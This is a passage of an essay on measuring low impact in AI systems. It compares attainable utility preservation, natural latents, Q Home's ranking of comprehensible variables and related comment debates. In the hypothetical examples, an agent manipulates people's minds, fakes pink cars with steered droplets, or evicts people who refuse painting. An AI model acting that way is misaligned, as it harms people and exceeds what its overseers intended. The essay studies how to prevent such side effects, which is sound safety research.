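If this is right, there is a principled reason for AUP's penalty to exclude air molecules. Suppose a goal rewards one exact arrangement of the air over another continent. The agent has no practical way to bring about that arrangement, so none of its actions changes how well it could pursue the goal. The penalty would come from goals the agent can affect, such as ones that depend on whether a city exists.

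The argument is informal, and its conclusion depends on the agent's abilities. An agent that could measure and set the 50th digit of a chaotic system could control distant details that are noise for anyone else, so as its abilities grew, more details would count. Goals about nearby arrangements of molecules could still affect the average. AUP's poor results in SafeLife with several goals are weak evidence against relying on an average in practice, because the agent may have had trouble learning so many goals.

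Wentworth expects AUP to more or less work for telling an AI not to mess up the rest of the world, but doubts such an AI could do much. The example in the interview is an exotic material that takes enormous amounts of energy to make. A low-impact AI would make as little of it as possible and try to stop people from building new industries with it, since that would change the world too.

### What could people comprehend?

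The pseudonymous writer Q Home starts from people instead of physics. *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?* (2025) proposes that, by default, people care only about variables they could in principle easily comprehend or influence. The argument is that people couldn't have pursued things in the past that were too hard to comprehend or influence, and that new values grow out of simpler, similar ones.

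Q Home would rank variables by a few simple properties that make them easy to follow or influence. A green ball, for example, is easy to follow if it moves continuously, smoothly and slowly and doesn't have countless parts. It is easy to influence if simple actions change what it does. By this ranking, people are most likely to care about diamonds and images of diamonds, less likely to care about the individual atoms in the diamonds, and least likely to care about quantum entanglement between those atoms and other objects.

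For low impact, the ranking separates effects that coarse variables can explain from effects that only finer variables can explain. Effects of the finer kind are undesirable by default. Q Home applies this to the instruction to paint all cars pink:

- The agent may use paint, but may not steer individual water droplets in the air to create an illusion of pink cars.
- People's mental states may change because they notice a pink car, but not because the car has some strange subliminal effect on them.
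- The agent may try to use fewer drops of paint, but may not try to minimise its effect on individual atoms.

The third rule would also count against the nanotechnology that Yudkowsky expected an AI to use to cancel butterfly effects. The second rule helps decide which consequences of pink cars a measure should allow, since noticing a color is an ordinary process, unlike runaway replication by tiny machines.

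On its own, though, the principle restricts an agent's methods more than the size of its effects. An agent could use only trucks and locked doors, which anyone can comprehend, to evict everyone who refused to have their car painted. To prevent this, the designers would need a separate penalty for large changes to coarse variables. The principle also makes some good plans look suspect, such as using a new drug, which works through molecules. Q Home would let designers permit fine control in a limited part of the environment, but the designers would have to decide where.

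In the comments on the post, TsviBT argues that human values are provisional. A friend is another mind that you never fully comprehend, and the chance of being surprised is part of the point of friendship. Q Home replies that people care about comprehensible properties of incomprehensible things. For example, wanting a video game's random number generator to have a particular value at each moment is complicated, but wanting to leave it alone is simple. An agent could likewise leave a friend's mind alone. TsviBT objects that this describes short-term versions of human values, and also doubts that anyone could tell which concepts an AI is optimising through.

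That doubt is harder to answer. Q Home assumes that the AI forms its concepts in a special language that makes their complexity measurable, which an ordinary trained network does not do. Q Home concedes that defining a language for a safe and useful AI more or less restates the alignment problem, but argues that the ranking shows how to approach it.

David Manheim's counterexample is delicious food, which people pursued for thousands of years without understanding chemistry or the brain. Q Home accepts that judgements about what is delicious depend on brain processes nobody can inspect. But an agent doesn't need to know which chemicals taste good to avoid changing how foods taste to people. Similarly, it could avoid interfering with human values without knowing exactly what they are. Manheim replies that people can evaluate options they have tried, but simple extrapolation from these gets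 worse as the options become less familiar. This is a stronger objection to teaching an AI human values than to an impact measure, which tries to keep the world close to familiar conditions.

Another commenter points out that pink paint is itself sophisticated. An agent that started with no technology might find it easier to manipulate people's minds than to rebuild the industry that makes paint. If the ranking instead treated anything readily available as simple, the agent would switch from paint to holograms once holograms were on the market. Q Home answers that being expensive is different from being hard to comprehend, and that the complicated steps in making paint are acceptable if the AI keeps them almost completely isolated from people.

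### Finding the dog inside the model

Gietelink Oldenziel's suggestion to use the structure function came up in the same comments. Q Home had asked for a measure of complexity that works for different kinds of models and a way to identify the same object, such as a diamond, in two of them. Gietelink Oldenziel thought algorithmic statistics suited the second task as well, since it can describe two different models that contain the same string.

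Q Home replied with the example of a long video of dogs. The structure function supplies programs that each generate a set of videos containing the original. One of these programs might simulate atoms. The dogs in it would be stable clouds of atoms, but neither the structure function nor a measure of similarity between videos helps anyone find those clouds.

In algorithmic statistics, a model is just a set, so a program that tracks dogs and one that tracks atoms are the same model if they list the same videos. Version A compares these sets, but a measure that checks whether a particular dog is still alive has to identify that dog, and the theory lacks a way to do that.

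Q Home proposes to allow only programs whose internal parts resemble simple patterns in what people see. If a simple program describes dog-shaped patches of pixels, then a program with a similar internal structure should describe the physical objects that cause them, and the dogs in it would be easy to find. Nobody has made this proposal precise. Like other restrictions on the class of models, it would treat any structure outside the class as noise. Here that is deliberate, because Q Home thinks people don't care about the inner workings of whatever lies outside.

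### How much do people still have to specify?

The table applies the four methods to three people whom a purely statistical measure fails to protect. The results for natural latents and for Q Home's ranking assume that the measure compares each variable with its baseline value.

| Method | What people supply | Patient who loses power | Sarah, whom a stranger replaces | Hermit nobody knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
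| Human-chosen distance | Judgements of how different outcomes are | Counts if the judges know about the patient | Counts if the judges know about the swap | Counts if the judges know the hermit exists |
| Information bottleneck | A variable Y | Counts if Y depends on the ventilator | Counts if Y depends on who she is | Counts if Y covers the hermit |
| Natural latents | A division of the world into parts | Counts if the outage leaves traces elsewhere | Counts, because many people remember her | Depends on the division |
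| Q Home's ranking | Properties that make things easy to comprehend | Counts as much as any other household | Counts as a sudden change | Counts as much as anyone else |

Whether information about the hermit counts as structure can depend on how the world is divided into parts. If the parts are cells, the hermit's genome is close to a natural latent, because almost every cell in the hermit's body contains the same genome. If the parts are distant valleys, hardly any information about the hermit gets from one to another. Requiring information to travel further excludes more molecular noise from the structure, but it also excludes more information about people.

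The last two methods give different results if Sarah is replaced by an exact duplicate. Her friends' memories fit the duplicate as well as they fitted her, so the latents that connect her to those memories keep their values, and a measure based on those latents would allow the swap. Q Home's ranking includes continuous movement among the properties that make things easy to follow, so a measure based on it would register that one body vanished and another appeared. Parfit would agree with the first result and Grau with the second.

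Yudkowsky's worry applies to the human-chosen distance and the bottleneck, which keep little of the simplicity that made low impact attractive, because people have to anticipate nearly everything worth protecting. Natural latents and Q Home's ranking could keep more of it. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth uses the way babies learn words to illustrate how much less people might have to specify. There are about a million possible pictures made of 20 black or white pixels, so there are about 2^1,000,000 ways to sort them into apples and everything else. Finding the right way by brute force would take about a million labelled pictures. Babies learn what an apple is from one or two examples, so they must already be choosing among far fewer candidates.

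If natural abstractions provide that list, people could point out what they care about with a few examples of each thing. Suppose the list has a million entries, of which 10,000 matter. Picking out each one takes about 20 bits, so picking out all 10,000 takes at most 200,000 bits. That is a manageable amount to teach, though "have fewer side effects" seemed to have a simple core that would take much less.

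People would also have to supply weights. The outages and the directions of the parked cars are both easy to see, and both can leave traces in many people's memories, so both could be on the list. Neither natural latents nor Q Home's ranking gives a reason to weight a power cut at the patient's house more heavily than a thousand cars facing the wrong way.
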